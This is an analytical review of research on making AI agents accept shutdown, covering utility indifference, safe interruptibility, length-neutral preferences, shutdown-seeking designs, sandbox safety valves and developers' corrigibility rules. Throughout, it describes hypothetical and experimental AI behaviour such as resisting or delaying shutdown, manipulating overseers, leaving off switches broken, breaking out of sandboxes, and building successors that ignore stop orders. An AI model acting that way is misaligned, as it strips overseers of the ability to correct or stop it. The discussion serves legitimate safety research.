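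Strict rankings also work badly when risks are small. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else, so it refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive could kill someone. They think a shutdown order avoids this problem because it is clear and because people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot can take over when the autopilot switches off. But a robot can rarely be certain that it will receive an order or be able to carry it out. If it ranks its options first by the probability of complying, even a tiny improvement in that probability outranks its task, and it could spend all its time maintaining its off switch.

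Their game also assumes that the person's instruction is fixed before the robot moves. In practice, a robot might influence whether people ask it to stop. If they never ask and it finishes a task worth 100, it gets (1, 100). If they ask and it shuts down before finishing, it gets (1, 0). It has followed instructions in both cases, so only the task score separates them, and the robot has a reason to hide anything that might lead people to ask it to stop.

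## Can an agent be made indifferent to being switched off?

An AI that loses nothing when people switch it off has no reason to hide anything from them. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes one way to build such an AI. In its example, a guard is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would get around this threat by first taking control of the explosives or the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would leave the explosives alone, because disabling them would only add a step that could fail.

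Armstrong wanted to achieve this without anyone having to understand the AI's goals. He chose an event X and changed the AI's utility function u only in the worlds where X happens:

v = u − U(X happens) + U(X doesn't happen)

U stands for the utility the AI would expect in each case, given the same history up to that moment. The two corrections make the AI value X and its absence equally, whatever u contains, and developers can then arrange for X to set off the explosives. Armstrong preferred X to be a quantum measurement, because its probability stays fixed. He also noted that people probably couldn't sort all possible worlds by their histories, as the formula requires, and that leaving this to the AI could be dangerous.

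### Five requirements for a shutdown button

In Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the event is a person pressing a shutdown button, which an agent can influence much more easily than a quantum measurement. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
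3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build helper programs and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The simplest way to try to make an agent indifferent to being switched off is to give it a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 100 from its task. A smaller reward for shutting down gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, and a larger one gives it a reason to get the button pressed. A reward of exactly 100 makes it indifferent only until its prospects change. If it discovers a way to get 200 from the task, it will resist shutdown again.

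The payment therefore has to follow the agent's own expectations. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal task, U_S one that rewards shutting down properly, and a the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. Soares and colleagues define the combined utility as

- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), if someone does.

The compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

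If the task is worth 100 and shutdown 0, f is 100 − 0 = 100, and the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without f, the agent would give up 1 unit of utility to rule out a 20 per cent chance of shutdown. Once f is added, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100 if it does nothing and 99 if it resists, so it does nothing. It won't give up any utility to get the button pressed either.

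The agent still shuts down when the time comes. By then it has already taken its first action, so f is a constant and its remaining choices differ only in U_S. If shutting down scores 0 on U_S and carrying on scores −10, it shuts down.

### Why the agent won't repair the button

Suppose the cable that lets the button stop one of the agent's machines has come loose, and reattaching it would lower the agent's utility by 1. The agent expects a utility of 99 if it makes the repair and 100 if it doesn't, so it doesn't reattach the cable.

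Adding a penalty for failed shutdown to U_S doesn't help. Suppose the agent scores −1,000 if it keeps running after someone presses the button. The compensating term rises to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, and the agent still expects 100 in total. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however large the penalty is, as long as repair lowers the agent's score at all. If the agent could gain 1 by using the cable for something else, it would do so. For the same reason, it won't accept any inconvenience to make a helper program obey shutdown commands, so the design fails the fourth requirement.

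The formula succeeds by making the agent behave, until someone presses the button, exactly like one that pursues the normal task and is certain nobody will ever press it. This also causes the failure, because such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues see a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements, because maintaining a button takes effort that could otherwise go to the normal task, and nobody has said how much effort is right.

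They found a second defect, which they call managing the news. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent also receives the equivalent of 10 after tails. Its expected utility has doubled, although the coin is as likely to land tails as before.

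A small arm is harmless enough, but an agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its work goes badly, so that people shut it down and the formula compensates it as if the work had succeeded. It would also have a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news. Soares and colleagues think this might be fixed by basing the compensation on what would have happened without the press, rather than on what can be inferred from the absence of a press, but they are less hopeful about the loose cable.

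### Later versions of indifference

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts the indifference idea to agents whose utility functions change while they run, because an agent that expects such a change may try to manipulate it. According to Soares and colleagues, agents built this way don't fail to preserve their shutdown behavior, but they still act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

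Carey shows that it matters when the compensation is calculated. In a naive version, the calculation happens once the agent has reached the place where people can stop it, and the agent receives what it would expect from continuing from there. Suppose that is 90, while a route on which nobody can stop it leads to 100. The agent takes the second route, even though it would lose nothing from shutdown itself. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

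Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) keeps the five requirements and adds a sixth. It develops a detailed model of an agent that can reason about preserving its own utility function, and proves that the agent meets all six requirements under stated conditions. A real system might not satisfy those conditions.

*Human Control* (2023) lists some conditions under which indifference is enough. People must stay watchful, the agent must remain able to obey a shutdown order whatever it did earlier, and caution must have no downside for the agent. Even then the guarantee is weak, and the agent does not prepare for an order to stop. Engineers could perhaps make up for this by inspecting the shutdown button every morning. This is reasonable for a factory robot, but much less so for software that starts hundreds of helper programs an hour.

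*Absolutist AI* (2023) concludes that the balancing is nearly impossible to get right and proposes abandoning it. An absolutist AI would prefer that nobody press the button, but it would have a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. Instead of matching two utilities exactly, developers would have to specify these duties so precisely that an AI motivated to find loopholes couldn't find one.

### Learning from interruptions

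The agents discussed so far know about the button from the start, but an agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid the button without knowing about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone switches it off and carries it indoors, so it gets 0. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though its owner wanted it to favor carrying boxes in and nobody intended the interruptions to affect what it learned.

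Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by treating an interruption as a change to the agent's behaviour rather than a feature of the world. When someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", determines the agent's actions for a while. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action toward a target:

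- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This example assumes γ is close to 1 and covers only one trip. Q-learning calculates the value of going out from the best next action, which is carrying a box, worth 1. The result is about 1, however often someone intervenes. Sarsa averages over what actually happens next. Half the time the robot is forced to stop and gets 0, so the value of going out is 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors for 0.6.

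Sarsa needs only a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the learning rule replaces the forced action in its update with one that the agent's own policy might have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version learns the same behaviour as Q-learning in the long run.

Their proofs require that the button sometimes fail. If every trip outside ended in an interruption, the robot would never learn what carrying a box is worth. The probability that a press takes effect therefore starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. For example, they prove that a probability of 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, a press works about 86 per cent of the time at step 1,000 and 93 per cent at step one million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

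### What safe interruptibility leaves out

The theorem for these two methods assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can't make an irreversible mistake. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but no computer could run that agent. They also assume that the reward function is correct, whereas people trying to switch off an agent during a takeoff would often be doing so because its reward function is wrong.

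The agent also resumes after these interruptions. Like an agent with utility indifference, one that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again takes no precautions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night. Its owner would like it to put down what it is carrying five minutes earlier, but the two researchers think this may require a completely different solution.

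They left open whether the result covers policy search, a family of methods that adjust how likely the agent is to take each action, without having to estimate each action's value. This question has become more important since 2016, because developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Leike and colleagues trained two agents in a small simulated world with an off switch. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while an agent using A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, learned to resist it. The A2C result is to be expected, because interrupted runs receive less reward and the method makes the actions that led to them less likely.

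Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that the agent might still resist shutdown in situations it hasn't encountered. A capable agent could also learn about off switches by reading, even if it had never been interrupted.

### No preference about how long to run

Unlike utility indifference, Thornley's own proposal does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Thornley wants an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

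Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. The fact-finding agent from Thornley's second theorem could be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. That limit doesn't apply to an agent that can't rank short lives against long ones. Such an agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with either 4 or 5, though it prefers 5 facts to 4 in lives of equal length. It has one ranking for short lives and another for long ones, and no single utility function can represent both.

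Thornley and colleagues define these terms by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be a poor safeguard. They reply that a real-world agent almost never chooses the length of its run directly. It chooses between gambles that make longer runs more or less likely, and it should behave differently in those choices.

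In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that if an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and meets some other conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how its choices affect how long it runs. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of being shut down early, and will achieve a utility of 10 if it is and 100 if it isn't. It could prevent early shutdown, but the effort would lower its utility by 1, to 9 in a short run or 99 in a long one. Since the agent would do worse at either length and ignores the change in its chance of a long run, it would not make the effort.

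| | Short run | Long run | Ordinary agent expects | Thornley's agent calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Resist | 9 | 99 | 99 | 81 |

An ordinary agent counts the shift from short runs to long ones as a gain, so it resists shutdown. Thornley's agent keeps the probabilities at 20 and 80 per cent in both rows. For this agent, resisting only makes each kind of run slightly worse, so it complies. It would comply even if the long run were worth a million, as it might be in a takeoff.

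The argument works only if resisting shutdown would hinder the agent's work at least slightly. If disabling the switch improved its work in both short and long runs, perhaps because it could use the parts, the agent would disable it. It also wouldn't use resources to repair a broken switch, because the repair would only make short runs more likely. In both respects it resembles the agent with the loose cable, and its preferences alone don't stop it from building successors that resist shutdown.

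### A reward that depends on past choices

An ordinary reward would teach an agent to prefer whichever length earns more. Thornley and colleagues therefore make the agent play the same short game many times in a row and reduce the reward for a length that it has chosen too often. In the ith game, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. If it had spread its choices evenly, N would be (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, so a long run has no advantage just because it offers more coins.

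Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent has taken three long runs and one short one. In the fifth game, a perfect long run earns 0.8^(3 − 2) = 0.8, and a perfect short run earns 0.8^(1 − 2) = 1.25. The agent can't tell which game in the series it is playing, so it can't just alternate. Over a series of 32 perfect games, always taking the long run would earn about 9, while choosing each length with equal probability would earn about 35 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward performs as well as possible at each length and chooses between the lengths with equal probability.

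They measure usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen, and neutrality as how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses them equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

The first experiments used very simple agents on small grids. In one grid, the game ended after four steps unless the agent walked over a button that added four more, and coins worth 1, 2 and 3 lay in different places. The agents needed few extra games to learn to be useful and neutral.

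Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks. They trained agents with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids the agents hadn't seen in training. With the usual reward, neutrality was 0 under both methods, and usefulness was 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. With the new reward, neutrality was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, and usefulness was 0.74 with both. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected the gain in usefulness, and suspect that acting partly at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids. A2C had taught an earlier agent to resist shutdown, but with the new reward it produced an agent that mostly didn't favour either length.

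### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the coin game and tested it on 1,000 new ones with larger coins. A model trained with the usual reward took the longer run every time. The model trained with the new reward took the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never picked a run when a better one of the same length was available.

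They then gave the models 100 prompts in which they could raise their expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce oversight. The usual model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the new one 47 per cent. The drop is large, but a model that had merely learned to pick at random between two options would score roughly the same as the new one.

*Towards shutdownable agents* reports newer experiments in the same series that are better designed to rule this out. They used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,048 training prompts from 40 kinds of task. The test for resistance had the same structure as the table above. Each of 500 prompts let the model make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score within each length. The models had seen only guaranteed outcomes in training, so choosing between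 gambles was new to them.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

If the models had just learned to choose at random, the second row would have moved toward 0.5. Llama started below 0.5 and fell further, and Qwen fell from above 0.5 to below it, so both had learned something closer to the intended preference. But developers usually let a model pick among its options in proportion to their probabilities, and with that method both models would still have paid to delay shutdown in about a quarter of cases.

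Three further sets of prompts tested how precisely the models had learned the rule. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score in runs of every length, was nearly indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and weakly disfavoured it when it made every run worse. This matches the theory, under which an agent tampers with shutdown when that helps its work. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when it should have been willing, which is the safer error but means it had learned a somewhat different rule.

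This shows that training can produce the pattern in multiple-choice questions that state every probability. We don't know whether it would persist in an agent that works for days with real tools. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate computers. They also expect the pattern to be easier to train reliably than good values, because developers can observe how long a run lasted but can't directly observe whether an agent wants the right things. If that expectation is wrong, the method would fail in the same cases as the training it is supposed to back up.

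### Money pumps and competence

Critics of incomplete preferences have long argued that they leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. Suppose the fact-finding agent expects a long life with 5 facts, and someone offers it a short life with 3 facts instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers it a long life with 4 facts, and it may accept again for the same reason. It now has a long life with 4 facts when it could have kept one with 5.

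The usual reply is that the agent can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the long life with 5 facts, it refuses the one with 4. This stops the pump, but the agent now keeps its short life every time someone offers it that long one, and the design was meant to prevent it from always choosing one length over another. If the first trade had gone from a short life to a long one, the same rule could make the agent hold on to the long life. The problem arises only in particular sequences of offers, and nobody knows how common these would be for a working AI.

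A more practical worry is whether the agent would be competent. The usefulness score ignores what the agent loses by choosing a short run, so the small Llama model got a perfect score even though it took the smaller coin more than half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by useful, but argue that an agent outside the laboratory would seldom face such a choice. It would behave like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect how long it runs, and would still want to do as well as possible in the time it has. Developers can also make it value early results more than late ones, so that it doesn't delay.

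An agent indifferent to shutdown might neglect anything whose only benefit is a longer run. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot has no reason to make a detour to the charger. Developers could define shutdown more narrowly, so that a robot with a flat battery counts as still running but delivering nothing. It would then compare two runs of the same length, one with deliveries and one without, and go to the charger. But a narrower definition gives the agent a reason to resist more of the ways people could stop it. If people couldn't reach the official button and ordered a power cut instead, the agent might treat that like a flat battery and try to avoid it.

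## Can an agent be given the goal of shutting down or of obeying a shutdown order?

An agent that wanted to be off wouldn't care whether people used the official button or cut the power. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that a small change to an agent's rewards can make it want to be off. They studied idealised agents that no computer could run. When such an agent dies, its observations and rewards stop, and it values this exactly as it would a future in which every reward is 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if its ordinary rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but shifting them to between −1 and 0 makes death the best outcome.

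Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 on each of its next ten steps. Staying on is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the first chance to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally has no effect on behaviour, because it lowers the value of all the options equally. It changes behaviour here because death was never assigned a reward, so its value stays at 0 when the rewards are lowered.

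Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire. A sufficiently competent agent would destroy itself instead of continuing to improve, and nobody would have to define "dangerous" in advance. They add that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a hard design problem.

### Work as the price of shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a design for useful AI in which the AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and something in its surroundings keeps it from reaching that goal too easily. For example, people lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and promise the AI access once it has done its work. The AI does the work if it can't crack the code, but if it has learned to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using that skill on other people's computers.

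Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values being off at 100 and loses 1 for every hour it keeps running. The work takes ten hours, so doing it is worth 90. Trying to open the safe takes one hour and succeeds with probability q. If the attempt fails, the AI can still do the work, so trying is worth

99q + 89(1 − q) = 89 + 10q

This is more than 90 only if q is above 0.1. An AI with a 2 per cent chance of cracking the code goes straight to work, while one with a 50 per cent chance tries the safe first. The AI becomes more likely to end its own run as its skill grows. This would be a great advantage in a takeoff, because nobody would have to notice the danger or decide what to do about it. Noticing the danger was the slowest part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack.

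Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. Developers could define shutdown as the AI's compute use falling below some threshold, and train the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They concede that this training could also go wrong, since the AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

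### A safety valve between two sandboxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a version of the design in which the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the shutdown button just outside it. The AI's first goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button, and its second is to help people through a restricted channel such as text messages. Alternatively, shutdown is its only goal, and people promise to grant it in return for good work.

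Developers should design the inner sandbox so that the AI can open it with any ability that would worry them. To detect unrestricted internet access, they could set up a website and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. To detect skill at manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people think, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

Conitzer lists four assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous combination of capabilities there must be a weaker one such that

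- an AI with the weaker capabilities, or anything above them, can leave the inner sandbox;
- people test an AI somewhere between the two levels before they try anything stronger;
- that AI does leave at once and press the button;
- people then stop building stronger AI.

He considers these assumptions very strong and states them mainly to show what could go wrong. A fast takeoff threatens the second assumption. Suppose the inner sandbox opens at a capability of 50 and danger begins at 100. If each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the developers go from 40 to 60, and the valve works. If each generation is three times as capable, they go from 40 to 120 and never test an AI in between. With these thresholds, they can be sure of catching the AI only if each generation is less than twice as capable as the last.

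The fourth assumption depends on people, and I find it the least plausible. A developer whose AI keeps switching itself off has a product that doesn't work, and the quickest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer himself worries about a race in which companies keep strengthening the sandbox to get their work done.

He also discusses how the valve could make an AI less useful or reliable. The AI might waste time looking for a way out, although a rational agent would soon give up, like the one with a 2 per cent chance at the safe. People might come to depend on an AI that finds its way out years later, so the puzzles should be ones that an AI solves immediately or never. And a language model trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the second objective.

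### Provoking people, or making sure of the result

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents in 2015 because such agents would manipulate people into switching them off. In the example above, doing the work is worth 90, but frightening the operators would be worth 98 if it got them to switch the AI off within two hours.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is a fault in the AI's surroundings, which developers can correct after a failure that leaves the AI safely off. They suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's compute until it can barely run and can't hurry them. If they keep it in that state for 20 hours, misbehaviour is worth only 78 to the AI, so it prefers to work.

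This works as long as the cut in compute makes the AI harmless. If it doesn't, people facing a dangerous AI will want it off immediately, which is what the AI was trying to achieve. The threat of a slow shutdown is therefore least believable when the misbehaviour is most serious, and an AI able to cause great harm might count on that.

Goldstein and Robinson also propose building shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to find faults in the process, and then using the same process to build AIs with ordinary goals. This avoids the problem of manipulated users but, as they acknowledge, removes the tripwire from the AIs that people use.

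A shutdown-seeking AI might also do something destructive to make sure it succeeds. If it expected that a failed attempt would be its last, it might try to disempower humanity first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block an attempt to disempower them, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. They add that an AI told to make a thousand paperclips may keep recounting them forever to check the total, whereas an AI that has shut down can't take any further precautions.

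The reply is convincing for an AI with a working shutdown button within reach, but less so for one that wants to be off permanently. Switching off the chips leaves the weights intact, so the AI would have a reason to destroy every copy of them, and perhaps to stop anyone from training it again. Goldstein and Robinson mention the extreme case of an AI that regards all similar systems as itself and tries to destroy the world to be sure they are all off. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might instead set up defences to protect itself while it was off.

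Conitzer tries to rule out such behaviour by making a quick and graceful exit part of the goal. He asks for an AI whose goal is to shut down by pressing the button, because an AI that aimed only to press the button might do so without shutting down, and one that aimed only to be off might blow up the world. But the developers still have to train the AI to have exactly this goal, and shutdown was supposed to be an attractive goal because it was simple to specify.

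### Obeying an order, and giving the right one

Most developers would prefer an AI that does its ordinary work and stops when someone tells it to. *Human Control* defines a property of this kind, shutdown instructability, in a model where the AI first acts, a person then decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the AI responds. It has three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the AI and any helper systems it has started shut down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where the person wouldn't normally have asked.
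- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be worse off on average if the AI continued. They may also ask when they don't need to.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level, which the model sets at 0. The AI therefore can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

An AI that meets all three conditions gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing looks worse than shutdown, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the obedient AI complies. In all other cases, continuing looks at least as good as shutdown. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0. The guarantee applies only to the average outcome, so a disaster that the person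 could not have foreseen is still possible.

Obedience isn't enough unless the person is also vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they want it. *Human Control* gives an example in which a person is equally likely to want the AI on or off, and normally asks for whichever they want. The AI can manipulate them first, so that they sometimes fail to ask for shutdown when they want it. Each such failure lowers their utility by 4. An AI built with utility indifference manipulates the person, because its task rewards it for doing so, and then follows every instruction it receives. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the AI had simply shut down.

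*Human Control* compares this definition with several weaker ones.

| Property | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Obedience, vigilance and caution | The AI may manipulate people in ways that don't affect shutdown |
| Weak shutdown instructability | The same, but obedience only to orders the person actually gives | The AI may disobey in situations that haven't come up |
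| Shutdown alignment | The AI shuts down whenever continuing looks worse for the person | The AI may ignore orders and rely on its own reading of the person |
| Non-obstruction | The person does at least as well as with shutdown, even if their wishes and orders change | The AI may make itself indispensable |

The difference between the first and third rows matters most for an off switch. An AI that manipulates a person into giving the wrong order and then does the opposite is still shutdown aligned if it shuts down every time the person really wants it to. But if the person came to care simply about being obeyed, that AI would fail them completely, whereas an instructable AI would still serve them. The drawback of instructability is that it requires constant supervision.

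The definition also allows some surprising behaviour. An AI that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more compute could satisfy the definition, because a vigilant person would still prefer the AI to continue. The definition is also hard to build into a machine. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person, and if developers could specify that, they could make it the AI's goal, and orders would be much less useful. *Human Control* suggests partial substitutes, such as having AI systems debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, but doesn't claim that these would guarantee vigilance.

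### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University avoids the need for the person's full utility function by scoring an AI on five separate objectives, in this order:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones;
5. do the task.

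Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. If the AI acts without approval instead of waiting, its first score falls from +43 to −43, a loss of 86. It could gain at most 44 on truth, 21 on side effects and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so it waits. This is a finite version of Benavoli and colleagues' strict ranking, and it works only because the designer caps the value of the task.

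Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an AI following the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. This holds even if the person often makes mistakes, which would give the robot in the off-switch game a reason to act by itself. If the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly, the probability that it fails to behave this way is at most proportional to the error.

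The guarantee for a series of decisions is much weaker than it first appears. It assumes that every safety margin is larger than

2 × B × γ/(1 − γ)

where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task score, and γ is the discount factor. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight. Both can be true only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents for which a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one, and such an agent could hardly plan a research project. The limit on the probability of a violation also grows by a factor of more than nine with each additional step. At γ = 0.1, ten steps multiply it by over a billion, so it says nothing unless the errors are minute.

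Waiting for approval would also be a problem in practice, because people could not approve every action of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once. If they delegated approval to another AI, the guarantee would depend on that AI. Nayebi's proof that people benefit also assumes vigilance and caution, and he shows that without such assumptions a corrigible AI can leave people worse off.

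Nayebi proves that no program can determine in every case whether an AI that an attacker might have altered will ever misbehave. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes running, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A program can check a limited number of steps, and Nayebi considers this practical for tests of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but an agent that works for days produces far more.

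### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his overview, *0. CAST*, that training an AI to be corrigible as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea. Any other final goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction, and that reason may grow stronger than its corrigibility. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, therefore propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It would do useful work because those people wanted it done, and it would have no separate goal to protect when they wanted it to stop.

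This removes the conflict that Nayebi's weights are meant to manage, but the AI then has to distinguish empowering people from manipulating them. Any advice influences the person who hears it, and an AI with a slightly wrong idea of empowerment might steer its operators while believing it was serving them. It would have no separate commitment to honesty or to avoiding harm that might limit the damage. Such an AI is also only as safe as its operators are. Harms regards the plan as risky, and he has since written that parts of it may need a serious update. In October 2025 he told Wilbin that essentially nobody had tested the idea, in training runs or with benchmarks.

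### What developers write down

Developers' documents combine corrigibility with other goals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and generally puts this above the model's wider ethical judgement. Claude may object and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being stopped. If someone steals its weights, it should become passive and still not resist shutdown.

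Anthropic wants Claude to weigh its priorities together, with safety usually dominating, which is a less strict ordering than Nayebi's. Anthropic explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree, but doesn't want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on agreement. This is sensible, since an AI that accepted shutdown only when persuaded would fail precisely when its judgement was faulty. Harms would presumably object that an AI with strong ethical views has something to protect.

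OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids its models to adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or gathering resources as goals in themselves. Read narrowly, this rule does not cover the usual reason for expecting resistance, which is that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve some other goal. The coffee robot would disable its switch only to deliver the coffee. OpenAI has to rely on other rules to prevent that, such as those that require a model to stay within the scope people have agreed to.

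The companies train their models on rules like those in the two documents and on examples of following them, and hope the models will become disposed to comply. This doesn't force a model to follow the rules the way a computer executes a line of code. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. But nobody has shown that a large neural network meets the assumptions of Nayebi's theorems, so for now the theorems describe agents that no one has built, and the companies rely on training for the models in use.

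*The Veto Variable* cites Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable. This depends on how well the trained behaviour generalises to situations outside training, which tests can only partly establish. If a model shut down when ordered in all of 3,000 independent tests, one could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an order to 30,000 agents could still leave about 30 running, and the estimate applies only if the order comes in circumstances like those of the tests.

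## Would acceptance of shutdown survive self-improvement?

In a self-improvement loop, a new model soon replaces the old one, which may have written much of the new model's code and training data. If the new model doesn't accept shutdown, the tests its predecessor passed are of little use. Shutdown can also fail even when the agent itself obeys the order. Suppose an agent receives a shutdown order while 200 programs it has written are running experiments on other machines. The agent stops, but the programs keep running unless it wrote them to obey the order too.

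Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement for a shutdown button is therefore that any agents a corrigible agent creates must also be corrigible. In their example, an agent starting a construction project will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the button. But an agent with utility indifference, which wouldn't reattach a loose cable, won't spend even a minute programming this, even though people may then be unable to stop a crane.

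An agent that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to prefer a successor that obeys the shutdown button over one that ignores it, and the one that ignores it is probably a little easier to build. Acceptance of shutdown could therefore be lost in a single generation.

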